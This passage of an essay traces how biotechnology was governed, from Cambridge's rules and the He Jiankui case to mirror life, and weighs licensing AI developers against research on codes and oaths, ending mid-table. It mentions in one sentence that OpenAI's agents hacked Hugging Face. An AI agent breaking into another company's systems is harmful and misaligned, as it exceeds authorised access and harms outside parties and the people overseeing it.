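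In January 1977 this board recommended letting the research go ahead under rules somewhat stricter than NIH's. The city council put them into law, prohibiting P4 work, making the NIH guidelines compulsory and setting up a committee to supervise the universities' own safety committees.

Local oversight made work harder for some scientists. David Baltimore complained to MIT's provost that the city forbade work that NIH allowed, and some Harvard biologists had to borrow bench space elsewhere until their laboratory was ready. But the lay board did not impose the ban on the research that many scientists had feared.

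Cambridge's rules mattered most when companies arrived. In 1980 the biotechnology company Biogen was looking for an American site. Scheffler quotes internal documents in which an executive preferred Cambridge because its dispute over the technology was finished, while neighbouring towns might start one at any time. Biogen accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees. It objected mainly to a full permit review every year, and the city settled for an annual inspection. Another company, the Genetics Institute, tried Somerville, which had no rules, and faced 200 worried residents and a city government considering a ban. It eventually moved to Cambridge too.

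By 2024, ninety communities in Greater Boston had regulations on recombinant DNA, and the area had the densest cluster of biotechnology companies in the world. Scheffler argues that local regulation helped the industry grow. It didn't prevent the growth, but how much it helped is hard to determine, because Biogen's scientific advisers also insisted on being close to Harvard and MIT.

Outside checks can also weaken over time. By 1979 the Cambridge committee had lost too many members to function, and the council had accidentally repealed the underlying law the year before. The mistake came to light through an enquiry from Biogen. The city had repaired its rules by June 1982, and they bound Biogen, which NIH's guidelines did not. That month a Biogen technician poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink, and the company's president took water samples from the sewers and answered officials'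 questions.

### The wrong plasmid at UCSF

The first known breach of the NIH guidelines came from a race to copy the insulin gene. In January 1977 the RAC provisionally approved a new plasmid called pBR322, but researchers could not use it until NIH's director certified it. News of the approval reached UCSF by telephone. Axel Ullrich, a German researcher who had been in the country for six months, apparently thought this meant he could start, and he began work on the rat insulin gene.

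Cook-Deegan accepts that this was an honest mistake at first. But the laboratory learned on 4 February that NIH had not certified the plasmid, and Yi reports that the scientists there kept working with the clones. Ullrich destroyed the bacteria on 19 March, after his department head discussed the matter with NIH's deputy director. He then repeated the work with a certified plasmid. When UCSF announced the result at a press conference in May, the laboratory's directors did not mention the breach.

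A reporter for the journal *Science* broke the story in September. The next month, The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that other scientists were asking how UCSF had finished so quickly when a Harvard group doing similar experiments was taking much longer. UCSF and NIH both investigated and took no further action. Cook-Deegan thinks evidence from a later patent case raises doubts about how thorough those investigations were.

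The experiment endangered nobody. The new plasmid turned out to be safer than the alternatives, and NIH certified it that July. But Congress was debating legislation in the spring of 1977, and Cook-Deegan believes that news of a violation might have led to much stricter rules. Anyone who wanted Congress to trust scientists had a good reason to keep quiet. Respect for the guidelines was also declining. Yi cites an observer in Boyer's laboratory who wrote that among its young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

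### Martin Cline's patients

Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), knowingly broke the rules. In May 1979 he asked UCLA's ethics committee to let him try gene therapy on patients. The committee was still deliberating 14 months later when he treated two young women with thalassaemia, an inherited blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy. He had told the Israeli hospital and both patients that he would not use recombinant DNA, but he did. The committee rejected his proposal the day after he finished.

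Rumours spread among blood researchers. When an NIH bioethicist called to ask about them, Cline denied everything. NIH wrote to UCLA in September 1980, and the *Los Angeles Times* published the story in October. According to The Harvard Crimson's *UCLA to Investigate Geneticist* (1980), the university asked Cline to step down as head of his division during its inquiry.

Cline later resigned from that post for good. NIH ended several of his grants and, for three years, required him to attach its report on his conduct to new applications. He appealed the loss of one grant, worth $162,283. He complained that UCLA's committee was slow, lacked expertise and could not keep his ideas confidential. The Departmental Appeals Board upheld the penalty in *UCLA School of Medicine, DAB No. 340* (1982), ruling that a faulty review process would not excuse ignoring it.

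Cook-Deegan considers the punishment swift and fair, and thinks the damage to Cline's reputation hurt him most. Scientists judged the work and recommended the penalties, but they relied on government authority to impose them. NIH controlled the grants, and UCLA had signed an agreement with the government covering its staff's research on people, even abroad. Without these, Cline might have suffered only the damage to his reputation.

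### The reports NIH never received

After Cline, NIH asked the RAC to review proposals for human gene therapy in public, and by the end of 1996 it had considered 149. NIH's director then proposed abolishing the committee and leaving the reviews to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). After protests, the RAC survived with fewer members and a narrower job.

In September 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer with a liver disorder, died a few days after an injection in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. According to Live Science's *A tragic gene therapy death that stalled the field for a decade*, the FDA found that his liver had been working too poorly for him to qualify. The researchers had also failed to tell volunteers that animals had died after higher doses. The lead investigator, James Wilson, owned stock in the company developing the treatment, though he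 denied that money had affected the study.

The death also exposed a much wider failure to report problems. Researchers at NIH-funded institutions had to report serious adverse events in gene therapy trials to NIH immediately, but many reports arrived only after the case became public. California Healthline's *Reports Disclose 691 Deaths and Illnesses* counts 691 events, 652 of which had not previously been reported to NIH, so researchers had reported fewer than 6% properly. Many volunteers were already very ill, so the treatment may not have caused most of these events, but the RAC could hardly look for a pattern without the reports.

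By then, secrecy had commercial value. Lurie (2000) explained in *Letter in the Washington Post on Death of Jesse Gelsinger in Study* that the FDA could not publish the reports it received, whereas NIH could. According to a notice in the Federal Register, some researchers and sponsors had begun to label adverse events confidential, which prevented the RAC from reviewing them. Seachrist, who reported on the RAC's next meeting, wrote that even then some members resisted a proposal for new reporting standards.

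The government imposed the penalties. The FDA suspended the university's gene therapy trials in January 2000. The magazine Distillations reports that the university paid a $514,000 settlement and that Wilson accepted five years of restrictions on his research with human subjects.

### The gene-edited twins

Biologists had another chance to act early when CRISPR made it much easier to edit the DNA of human embryos. A child born from an edited embryo could pass the changes on to later generations. In January 2015, Berg and Baltimore joined a group of scientists, lawyers and ethicists in California to discuss this kind of editing, called germline editing. Two months later the group published a statement in *Science* that strongly discouraged anyone from trying it in patients while the public debate continued.

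*Trust in Science*, a 2017 paper on the proposed ban, notes that these scientists presented Asilomar as the original discussion of the same issues. That December, an international summit declared that going ahead without evidence of safety and broad public agreement would be irresponsible, but neither statement carried a penalty.

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a researcher in Shenzhen, China, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born later. Several American scientists had known about his plans but had not told the public. He Jiankui had even published his own ethical principles for embryo editing, in a journal that later retracted them.

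More than a hundred Chinese scientists quickly condemned He Jiankui's work on edited embryos, and David Baltimore called it a failure of self-regulation by the scientific community. The university in Shenzhen dismissed him. But the state imposed heavier penalties. In December 2019 a Chinese court convicted him of practising medicine illegally, sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan. Two colleagues received lighter sentences. China later made it a specific crime to implant an edited embryo.

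Reich was right that biologists ostracised He Jiankui for breaking their moratorium, but they did so after the gene-edited children were born, and the ostracism didn't end his career. He left prison in 2022 and soon announced a new laboratory.

### Mirror life

The latest appeal for restraint concerns mirror bacteria, which do not exist yet. Many of the molecules in living things could come in left-handed and right-handed versions, like gloves, but life uses mostly one version of each. A mirror bacterium would be built entirely from the opposite versions. Immune systems might fail to recognise it, and the viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack it.

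In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that a mirror bacterium, built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life, could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. They asked researchers not to make one, and funders not to pay for the attempt, unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe. Some of the 38 had been working towards mirror life themselves. The group thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away.

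About 300 people met at Asilomar in February 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 conference, when mirror life was still a recent concern. The organisers invited a wider range of people than in 1975 and added biological weapons and AI to the programme.

The mirror-life appeal is arguably a closer precedent for early action on AI than the 1975 Asilomar meeting. Grace looked for evidence that the scientists at Asilomar had prepared for dangers 15 or more years away and found almost none. They were dealing with experiments they could already do. The scientists who warned about mirror life acted before anyone had a product to sell or a nearly finished experiment to lose. That probably made restraint easier to request, but it also means that people have had little temptation to ignore the request. Like the statements on embryo editing, the appeal is not binding.

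### Did self-restraint work?

A good deal of evidence supports a favorable view of Asilomar. The moratorium held, the rules kept up with the science, and Cook-Deegan knew of only two real violations of the guidelines, one at UCSF and one by Cline. He thinks rigid legislation in the 1970s would have been a serious mistake, because the feared hazards proved small and the research extremely useful.

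He also shows how a law can prohibit something legislators didn't have in mind. In the 1990s doctors proposed preventing some inherited diseases by moving the nucleus of a woman's egg into a donor's egg. German legislators had something very different in mind when they banned germline alteration, but the procedure was very likely a crime there. The RAC could have reviewed a similar proposal after changing one sentence of its policy.

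Critics reply that keeping legislators out was part of the purpose. *Trust in Science* quotes Berg's recollection that researchers feared "a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology". Self-interest doesn't make the rules bad, but it helps explain why the scientists kept to technical risks they could manage themselves. They left weapons and human engineering to other people or to nobody in particular. Companies that sell synthetic DNA later began to screen orders for dangerous sequences, but most did so voluntarily.

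Biologists also regulated themselves under the threat of law. NIH's director used the bills in Congress to argue for accepting the guidelines, since scientists who disliked the RAC could expect something worse from legislation. Whatever part conscience played, that threat and NIH's control of grants both encouraged scientists to comply.

Grace's objection is harder to answer. The dangers turned out to be close to non-existent, so nobody knows whether the precautions would have worked. The weakened bacteria, for example, were hardier than their designers believed. Grace imagines that organisms escape from laboratories about once a month and that safety rules halve the chance of an outbreak. The rules would halve the problem if the organism caused a brief stomach ache, but if it could destroy civilisation, they would only delay that by about a month.

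Biologists also never had to show that they would give up a whole line of research. They delayed some experiments and permitted most of them within two years. Grace doubts that a general sense of moderate danger, without strong evidence, would have been enough to stop them when they wanted to continue.

The record shows how well scientists obey rules they have made for themselves. They complied almost perfectly while the sacrifice was short and the field had few commercial interests. Compliance got worse as the rewards grew, and by 1999 researchers routinely failed to report adverse events. Official checks were also poor at finding violations. Journalists exposed the breach at UCSF and the gene-edited twins, Cline was discovered through gossip, and the missing reports came to light only after a death.

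Berg did not think the model would work everywhere. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) quotes his 2008 warning that once corporate scientists dominate a field "it will simply be too late". Participants in a follow-up meeting in 2000, including many of the original organisers, had already concluded that the 1975 approach no longer suited biotechnology, partly because commercial interests had undermined scientists' claim to govern themselves. Berg's warning applies to frontier AI, where corporate scientists already dominate.

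### Asilomar for AI

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers, executives and academics from other fields to the same conference centre. They produced the Asilomar AI Principles, a list of 23 statements on research, ethics and longer-term issues that thousands of people later signed. One principle is that developers should cooperate so that they do not cut corners on safety, and another is that an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided.

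Blue and Hogan argue that this meeting repeated the faults of 1975. Attendance was again by invitation, and the public could read the results but had no part in setting the agenda. Prominent critics of the industry were missing. They also object that wealthy people and technology companies with a stake in AI led the process, whereas publicly funded scientists had led the original. They find many of the principles vague and ask, for example, what would count as a "healthy" exchange between researchers and policymakers.

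The criticism of the guest list seems fair. Blue and Hogan are less convincing when they contrast the speculative dangers discussed in 2017 with the familiar laboratory risks of 1975. Grace found that scientists in the 1970s often called the hazards of recombinant DNA speculative too. The AI meeting's principles also cover weapons and ethics, in a sentence or two each, whereas Baltimore had set both topics aside.

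A larger difference is that NIH took up the 1975 statement on the day the meeting ended and turned it into conditions for grants the following year. California's legislature endorsed the AI principles in 2018, but nobody tied them to funding or to permission to release a product, so an AI company that ignored them risked some embarrassment at most.

Many of the biologists who signed the 1974 letter calling for a pause were asking their own laboratories to stop. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, citing its Asilomar principles, called for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 30,000 people signed its letter, but most had no such system to stop training, and no leading AI company agreed to the pause.

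## Is AI development enough like medicine or engineering to become a licensed profession?

NIH could make biologists follow the rules they had set for themselves because it could withhold their grants. Nobody has similar power over AI developers, but licensing would give it to a board, which could punish misconduct by taking away a developer's right to work, even if the employer approved of the misconduct. Doctors and many engineers are already licensed this way, and people who want to license AI developers usually choose one of those professions as the model.

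### How doctors, researchers and engineers got their rules

American medicine in the mid-1800s was a poor model for any profession. Sharma (2025) recounts in *AI's Hippocratic Oath* that perhaps half of Harvard's medical students could not write. Even educated surgeons would pick up a dropped instrument and keep operating without sterilising it again. Patients responded with a wave of lawsuits.

Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor, said in Fordham University's *Fordham Professor Chinmayi Sharma Imagines a Hippocratic Oath for AI* that doctors lobbied against licensing until lawsuits threatened their livelihoods, and then campaigned for it. Medical schools lengthened their courses and introduced entrance exams and basic science, and the American Medical Association helped standardise treatment. State boards now hear complaints against doctors and can fine them, restrict their practice or revoke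 their licences.

Rules for research on people followed abuses. In 1947, the American judges who tried Nazi doctors at Nuremberg set out conditions for experiments on human beings, starting with consent. This Nuremberg Code had no one to enforce it in the United States, and the Tuskegee syphilis study continued for another 25 years, until a journalist exposed it in 1972. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) describes the National Research Act of 1974 and the Belmont Report of 1978 as responses to Tuskegee and similar abuses. The Public Health Service had required committee review of the research it funded since 1966, but Congress did not write such a requirement into law until the 1974 act, which made ethics review boards compulsory at institutions that wanted federal money for research on people.

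In 1907 the Quebec Bridge collapsed during construction and killed 75 workers, and a royal commission blamed the errors of two engineers. Since 1925 Canadian engineers have held a private ceremony, with words by Rudyard Kipling, in which they swear an oath and receive an iron ring as a reminder of it. The first rings were not made from the bridge's wreckage, despite a popular story. Breaking the oath carries no penalty, and the provinces license engineers under separate laws. Texas began licensing engineers in 1937, the year a gas explosion at a school in New London killed about 300 people, most of them children.

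The 1981 collapse of walkways in Kansas City's Hyatt Regency hotel, which killed 114 people, led engineers to settle who is responsible for a design that many people worked on. Sharma describes how an engineer had verbally approved an unsafe change and later argued that each engineer was responsible only for his own part. The American Society of Civil Engineers disagreed and held that the engineer whose seal is on the final design is responsible for all of it. Missouri also revoked the licences of two engineers, which a professional society cannot do.

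Most of these rules followed deaths or a scandal, as Reich said they tend to. One exception was Wyoming, which became the first American state to license engineers in 1907, mainly because untrained people were submitting poor maps with their water claims. A licensing law for AI that came before a disaster would be unusual but not unprecedented.

### Sharma's licence

Sharma wants Congress to require a licence for anyone who builds commercial AI products. A federal board of practitioners and members of the public would decide which tasks count as AI engineering. Training a model would count, but she leaves open whether collecting the data or testing the finished model would too. Applicants would need an approved education and proof of competence. Once licensed, they would have to follow technical and ethical standards that the profession wrote, and a tribunal could suspend them or end their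 careers for breaking them.

Licensing would also change how courts treat AI engineers' mistakes. American courts have generally refused to treat bad software as malpractice, partly because programmers have no licences and no enforceable code. If AI engineers were licensed, a court would compare an engineer's decisions with what competent colleagues customarily do. An engineer who skipped a standard test could be held liable, but not one who followed a respectable minority view. Sharma expects employers to pay for malpractice insurance, as hospitals do, and therefore to be more cautious about ordering risky work.

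In *Setting a Higher Bar*, Sharma (2023) argues that making AI engineering a licensed profession would help engineers as much as the public, because their professional standards would give them a "trump card" against management. A hospital can't make a doctor see twice as many patients if that would mean treating them negligently. Similarly, if the profession decided that nobody should openly release the most capable models, Meta could not order its engineers to do so.

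Sharma restated the case in October 2026, after OpenAI's agents had hacked the technology company Hugging Face. She told Gosier (2026), in *To Ensure AI Safety, a Hippocratic 'Oath' for Developers*, that a profession would let engineers dissent without resigning. In 2023 she had written that legislation would have to come first, but she now said the change was "not a quick fix, like passing a law", and that engineers first needed places to meet and share what they know. Medicine had such places long before its licences meant much, so her newer approach is probably more realistic, though it is also much slower.

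The proposal's exemption for research laboratories and open-source projects has aged badly. Sharma argues that people working there are not building systems for the public, much as a scientist studying a new treatment is not practising medicine. But an AI agent can break into another company's computers whether or not it is on sale. Medical research is also a strange precedent for an exemption, because ethics review boards control it. A licence that covered only commercial products could miss the people who train and test the most dangerous models.

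### The developer who can be replaced

*The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development* (Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai, 2021) begins with a problem that developers often raised at conferences. They thought their own work was unethical, for example because a product discriminated against minorities, and asked whether they should risk their jobs over it. A developer who refuses to do the work loses her income, and the product still ships because the company can hire someone else to build it.

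Suppose a developer values her job at 10 and keeping a harmful product off the market at 4. The company can build the product if she or anyone else it can hire agrees to. If she refuses and someone else agrees, the company dismisses her. If everyone refuses, the company keeps her because it has no replacement.

| Her choice | Someone else would build it | Nobody else would build it |
|---|---|---|
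| Build it, with no licence to lose | 10 | 10 |
| Refuse | 0 | 14 |
| Build it, with a 20% chance of losing a licence worth 30 | 4 | 4 |

Without a licence, refusing is the better choice only if she is more than about 71% sure that nobody else will do the work. If the company could turn to ten other people, each deciding independently, each would have to be about 97% likely to refuse to reach that threshold.

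If she holds a licence worth three times her current job, the risk of losing it means that building the product brings her an average loss of 6 in the table. She should then refuse if she thinks there is more than about a 29% chance that the others will refuse. The others are also more likely to refuse, because they have licences to lose too. If the chance of losing the licence rose above one in three, she would do better to refuse whatever the others did.

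This situation is more hopeful than the prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by acting selfishly no matter what the others do. In this one, a developer who cares even slightly about the harm is happy to refuse once she trusts everyone else to refuse too. A code with no penalties could therefore work in principle, if developers believed in it strongly enough. But the pool of developers is large, and a single willing replacement is enough to make everyone else's refusal ineffective.

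Strümke and colleagues want AI development to become a single profession, with a licence for everybody who develops medium-risk or high-risk AI. National organisations would keep registers of developers and write the code of conduct, and governments would make the licence compulsory without dictating what the code said. They add that each company fears losing ground to less scrupulous rivals, and that this fear would disappear if no company could find developers for a harmful project.

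The paper acknowledges that professional codes may matter less than it suggests. Its solution also assumes that the company cannot take the work elsewhere. A licence valid in Norway or the United States does not bind a developer in another country. Sharma similarly told Gosier that she expects a slowdown in AI research to fail unless China agrees to one too. And refusal works only against projects the code clearly prohibits. If developers disagree about whether a product is harmful, as they might over a military contract, some licensed developers can build it with a clear conscience.

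### Is the comparison with medicine a fair one?

When Mittelstadt, of the Oxford Internet Institute, wrote his paper, at least 84 groups had published ethical principles for AI. Many of these resembled the principles of medical ethics, but he gave four reasons why they would work less well in AI development than in medicine.

Doctors and patients broadly want the same thing, and doctors have a legal duty to put the patient first. AI developers have no equivalent of a patient, since their employers answer to shareholders and the people a system affects may never have chosen to use it. Mittelstadt accepts that hospitals and drug companies also face financial pressure, but argues that strict regulation keeps them from putting money ahead of patients.

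This is a good reason to doubt medicine as the model, but it counts for less against engineering or accountancy. A property developer pays the structural engineer, and the people who use the building are strangers to both. Companies pay the auditors who check their accounts. Sharma shows that American courts gradually allowed outsiders to sue professionals, including accountants, whose carelessness had harmed them. Courts, legislatures and scandals within the two professions pushed them towards a loyalty to the public that they did not start with.

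Doctors have argued for centuries about what makes a good doctor. The American Medical Association adopted its code of ethics in 1847 and has rewritten it as doctors came to accept that patients should make their own decisions. AI developers, by contrast, come from several disciplines with different habits. They work in large teams on systems that no one person fully understands, and they may never see the people their decisions hurt.

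Sharma replies that professions acquire their standards by professionalising. The doctors who dropped their instruments also had few standards. In *AI Malpractice* (2024), the law professor Bryan Choi is more cautious. He observes that people who say AI developers owe the public special duties agree very little on what those duties are. For now he prefers strict liability, under which whoever is responsible for the system pays for the harm even if they were careful. He would introduce a malpractice standard later, for work that depends on expert judgement and on which experts still disagree.

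Choi's order of events seems sensible for most AI products, because strict liability doesn't require a court to know what good practice is. It is less useful where the harm could be too large for any company to pay for.

Hospitals use committees, accreditation and past cases to turn "do no harm" into specific instructions. AI developers lack comparable ways to apply principles such as fairness and dignity, which reasonable people interpret in conflicting ways. Mittelstadt predicts that developers will settle these conflicts however they like and drop whatever costs too much.

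Sharma concedes that existing standards, including ACM's code, are "threadbare" compared with the diagnostic manual psychiatrists use. That manual took six years, thousands of experts and several rounds of field trials and public comment. She thinks AI engineers could do something similar for each area where people use AI. She also thinks they already know enough to forbid the worst work, such as building a statistical model without understanding the statistics.

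Both views can be right, because how much a profession can agree on depends on the subject. AI developers could probably agree on how to run the pathogen test in the earlier example, who must see the result, and that someone must check a hiring tool for bias. They are much less likely to agree on which of several incompatible definitions of fairness the tool should satisfy, and a licensing exam would not settle that.

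Mittelstadt rightly notes that AI developers lack the legal accountability of doctors. A negligent doctor can lose a lawsuit and a career, while a developer expelled from the ACM or the IEEE can keep working. He is describing the lack of a licence, so the difference is not a reason to reject licensing, and he does not treat it as one. He calls it a "regulatory oddity" that we license people who provide a public service but not the people who build systems to replace them, and he suggests starting with the developers of high-risk systems such as facial recognition for the police. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (Corrêa, De Oliveira and Massmann, 2022) repeats most of his comparison and also concludes that the law should regulate developers.

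So he mainly objects to principles that nobody enforces. His more serious worry about licensing is that it focuses on bad individuals and does not address the company's business model. He wants an ethics of organisations as well, since employers will always limit what their developers can do.

Medicine also disciplines its members less effectively than these comparisons suggest. Sharma acknowledges that state medical boards lack staff and money and tolerate poor care as a result. A board's power to revoke licences matters less if it seldom has time to investigate. Sharma also quotes a description of professional discipline in general as "too slow, too secret, too soft, and too self-regulated".

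### Texas licenses software engineers

Texas came closest to trying out a licence for software developers. State law had reserved the title of engineer for licence-holders since 1937, which became awkward once many programmers called themselves software engineers. In June 1998 the state's engineering board voted to recognise software engineering as a branch of engineering with its own licence. Supporters hoped to improve teaching and practice, according to *A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing*, a sceptical article by academics in Houston.

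*Prioritizing Policies for Furthering Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the United States* (Hadley, 2022) reports that ACM opposed licensing, calling it "premature" and doubting that it would make software more reliable. ACM also withdrew from a joint project with the IEEE Computer Society to define what a software engineer should know, because it thought the project had become too closely tied to licensing. As a result, ACM, the largest society in the field, was not involved when others began work on a licensing exam.

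Texas issued its first software engineering licences in 1999, before there was a national exam, according to NCEES, the council that writes the national exams for American engineers. By 2009 the state had stopped issuing them while it waited for a national exam. NCEES cited an IEEE Computer Society survey in which two-thirds of working software engineers supported the exam, which suggested there would be demand for it. The exam was first held in 2013.

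Only 81 candidates took the NCEES software engineering licensing exam over five sittings, and just 19 people registered for April 2018. NCEES rules call for a review of any exam with fewer than 50 first-time candidates in two consecutive sittings, and it dropped this one after April 2019.

The software engineering PE exam failed even though the national society of licensed engineers, two IEEE bodies and the Texas board had developed it (NSPE, *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam*, 2018). IEEE-USA blamed the failure on a preliminary exam in general engineering, which many competent programmers had not studied for. According to Hadley, a more basic obstacle was that the law had wide exemptions and Texas did little to enforce it. For example, Texas exempts employees who work on their own company's products, as most programmers do. They could keep their jobs without a licence and had little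 to gain from getting one.

Hadley thinks this history is a bad sign for licensing AI developers. It shows that few programmers will seek an optional credential, even one that most of them say they support, but it is weak evidence about a compulsory one. An AI licence with the Texan exemptions would exclude nearly everyone at the frontier developers, because they work on their own company's products. Legislators would therefore have to start by removing the exemption that employers are most likely to ask for.

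### What licences do to quality and price

Many other occupations require a licence. Hadley estimates that almost a quarter of American jobs require one, and Sharma estimates nearly a third. Economists have therefore had many opportunities to measure the effects of licensing, and most of their findings are discouraging.

A 2015 White House review found higher prices under stricter licensing in nine of eleven studies, but better quality in only two of twelve. Economists later studied an American home-repair website and found that customers cared about reviews and prices but hardly noticed whether a tradesperson had a licence. Customers in states with stricter rules paid more and were no more satisfied.

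Licensing has had better results where customers cannot judge the work and mistakes kill people. Between 1900 and 1940, many American states and cities began to license midwives. A comparison of places that did so earlier and later suggests that licensing reduced deaths in childbirth by roughly 7%. AI development is probably closer to midwifery in 1900 than to plumbing, because the public can't inspect a model for dangerous knowledge, just as a pregnant woman had little way of telling a trained midwife from an untrained one.

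Much depends on what the licence requires. Sharma cites the finding that American cosmetologists need, on average, ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. Requirements like these mostly keep competitors out, so practitioners who control a licensing board have a reason to impose them. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled against North Carolina's dental board, whose members were mostly practising dentists, after it tried to stop non-dentists from whitening teeth.

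Sharma argues that critics of licensing generalise from the worst cases, and that even they accept it where consumers can't evaluate the service. That is fair, but midwife licensing is one favourable case among many unfavourable ones, and she offers no measurements of her own. Her safeguards are more persuasive. She would give half the board's seats to people who don't practise AI engineering, publish more about disciplinary cases, fund the board properly and possibly let the Federal Trade Commission enforce the standards.

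The usual worry that licensing would raise prices is less serious for the most capable models, because computing power makes up most of the cost of training one and somewhat higher salaries would not change the price very much. The greater harm would be to people trying to enter the field. A self-taught programmer with a good idea might have to spend years on an approved degree, while established companies could pay for their staff to qualify. Sharma answers that licensed engineers could leave large companies and use their credentials to attract investors. This would help someone start a small firm selling medical software, but it would not supply the computers needed to compete with a frontier developer.

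### Whom would the licence bind?

Sharma leaves the definition of an AI engineer to the board, and Strümke and colleagues leave it to be settled later. Jacob Turner, a barrister, and Tristan Goodman, an AI policy specialist, offered a definition in the Law Gazette in late 2023. British financial regulators cover people according to what they do, whatever their job title or degree. Turner and Goodman would likewise cover "an individual who develops AI systems in the course of business", which means anyone paid for the work.

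That definition works for the physicist or biologist who has become an AI developer, but it is harder to apply at the leading companies, where AI now writes most of the production code. If developing a system means writing its code, the main developer at these companies is software, which has no career to lose. If it means supervising the software that writes the code, the definition may include a manager who has never read it.

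Automation also weakens the argument about replacement. In the table, the developer's refusal stops the product only if nobody else will build it. A coding model is a very cheap replacement, and unless its maker has trained it to refuse that kind of work, she is back in the column where she loses her job by refusing and the product still gets built. The colleagues who would otherwise have had to agree to take over her work might never learn that she had refused it.

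One way around this is to require a licence for certain decisions, as with the engineer's seal. The law would require a licensed person to sign for each decision, such as starting a large training run, accepting the results of a safety test or releasing a model, whoever or whatever wrote the code. Sharma makes a similar proposal, that whoever gives final approval should answer for everything from the data to the testing. After the Hyatt Regency collapse, an engineer could not escape blame by saying that a colleague should have caught the mistake, and presumably the person who signed could not escape it by saying that a model wrote the code.

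A structural engineer can check a walkway by calculation, but no one can yet check a frontier model that way, and no one can read all the code that AI produces for a large company. A signature on an AI system would mean that the signer had seen the required tests, knew who had run them and had no good reason to distrust them. That is a narrower promise than an engineer makes about a building, though a tribunal could check it afterwards.

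Only a few companies employ most frontier developers, which makes a licence for signers easier to run because the register would be short and a board could examine every case closely. But most of the experts qualified to sit on the board would be current or former employees of the companies whose staff it judged. A signer who fell out with one employer would also have only a handful of others to apply to.

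The company would also choose who signs. As with the failed pathogen test, a refusal lasts only until another licence-holder agrees to sign, and among several hundred, someone will probably honestly think the test was too strict. A law could require the company to report every refusal to the licensing board, so that the second signer would know about the refusal and the board would know about both decisions. For much the same reason, some plans for a FINRA-style body would license safety officers who have duties to that body.

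## Do codes and oaths change how people behave?

A licence for signers would rest on the assumption that a formal duty changes what people do. Researchers have tested this on software developers, bank advisers and thousands of people playing games for small sums of money. Showing people a code has little measurable effect, and a promise about a specific act seems to have somewhat more. Enforcement probably matters more than either, but the evidence for this is also the most open to other explanations.

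### Reading the ACM code

In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine that they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half read that the company was built on strong ethical standards. The rest read that it was built on the ACM code, saw a short version of the code and could open the full text. Everyone then responded to 11 dilemmas, several adapted from questions programmers had posted online, by choosing between two actions or answering "unsure".

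The code made no significant difference to students' or professionals' answers on any dilemma. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software detected emissions tests and cut the cars' pollution only during them. Of the 49 professionals who saw the code, 21 said they would write the cheating software, as did 21 of the 56 who hadn't seen it.

This result is weaker evidence against codes than it first appears. With about 50 professionals in each group, the comparison could reliably detect only differences of roughly 27 percentage points or more, so it could easily have missed a useful effect. The group that did not see the ACM code had also just read about ethical standards, so the experiment tested whether the code adds anything to a general appeal to ethics. Participants also predicted their own behaviour, with no manager pressing them and no penalty for breaking the code.

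A more basic problem is that only 39 of the 105 professionals surveyed knew that ACM had a code of ethics.

Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether any of the dilemmas had reminded them of news stories. Nineteen students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal, and none of them had agreed to write the cheating software. This only hints that developers may learn more from one well-known disaster than from a page of principles, because students who follow the news may differ from their classmates in other ways. Still, it supports Ennals's 1989 complaint that Whitby's handbook worked through too few hard cases.

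### Having a code and enforcing it

Business researchers have studied company codes for much longer, but their findings conflict. Kaptein and Schwartz reviewed 79 studies in *The Effectiveness of Business Codes* (2008). About 35% found that codes worked, 16% found a weak effect, 33% found no significant effect and 14% had mixed results. One study found that a code could do harm. Kaptein and Schwartz attributed much of the disagreement to poor methods and inconsistent definitions of a code and of success.

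The meta-analysis *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels* (Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño, 2010) statistically combined the results of three decades of research into why people make unethical choices at work. Merely having a code had no detectable effect after accounting for other features of the workplace, such as its ethical culture. Enforcing a code was associated with fewer unethical choices.

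That distinction is probably the most useful result in this literature, but it comes largely from surveys that asked employees how well their employer enforced its code. Employees who see colleagues getting away with misconduct will say that enforcement is weak, so the misconduct may explain their answers, rather than weak enforcement explaining the misconduct. Well-run companies may also both enforce their codes and hire more honest people.

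Experiments like the one on the ACM code can't settle the matter either, because they test the effect of reading a code before answering a questionnaire. Unlike reading, enforcement gives a developer something to lose and makes her colleagues more likely to refuse too, as in the earlier example of the developer whom a company could replace. A proper test would put similar developers under the same code but impose a real penalty for violations on only some of them.

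### Oaths in the laboratory

An oath adds a personal promise to the rule. Research on such promises has an embarrassing history. In 2012 Shu and colleagues reported that people filled in forms more honestly if they signed the declaration before answering rather than after. They failed to repeat the result in 2020. The journal retracted the paper in 2021, after outside researchers found fabricated data in its experiment on the mileage drivers reported to a car insurer.

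In a well-known 2008 experiment on moral reminders, students cheated less on a puzzle test after trying to recall the Ten Commandments. In 2018, Verschuere and colleagues published repeats of the experiment from 25 laboratories, and their main analysis found no reduction in cheating.

The best evidence on oaths now comes from *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2024). Two of the several dozen researchers who worked on this study also co-wrote the retracted paper, but only the lead author managed and analysed the data. The team also registered its plans in advance and made the data public.

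The experiment had 21,506 participants in Britain and the United States. They earned an average of 49p by sorting numbers and then reported their income, knowing that 35% of the amount they reported would go to the Red Cross as a "tax". Anyone who reported less than they had earned kept more money. One group took no oath, and each of the other groups took one of 21 oaths, which the researchers had chosen from 98 suggestions.

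| What people promised | Average share of income reported | People who under-reported |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.3% | 31.3% |
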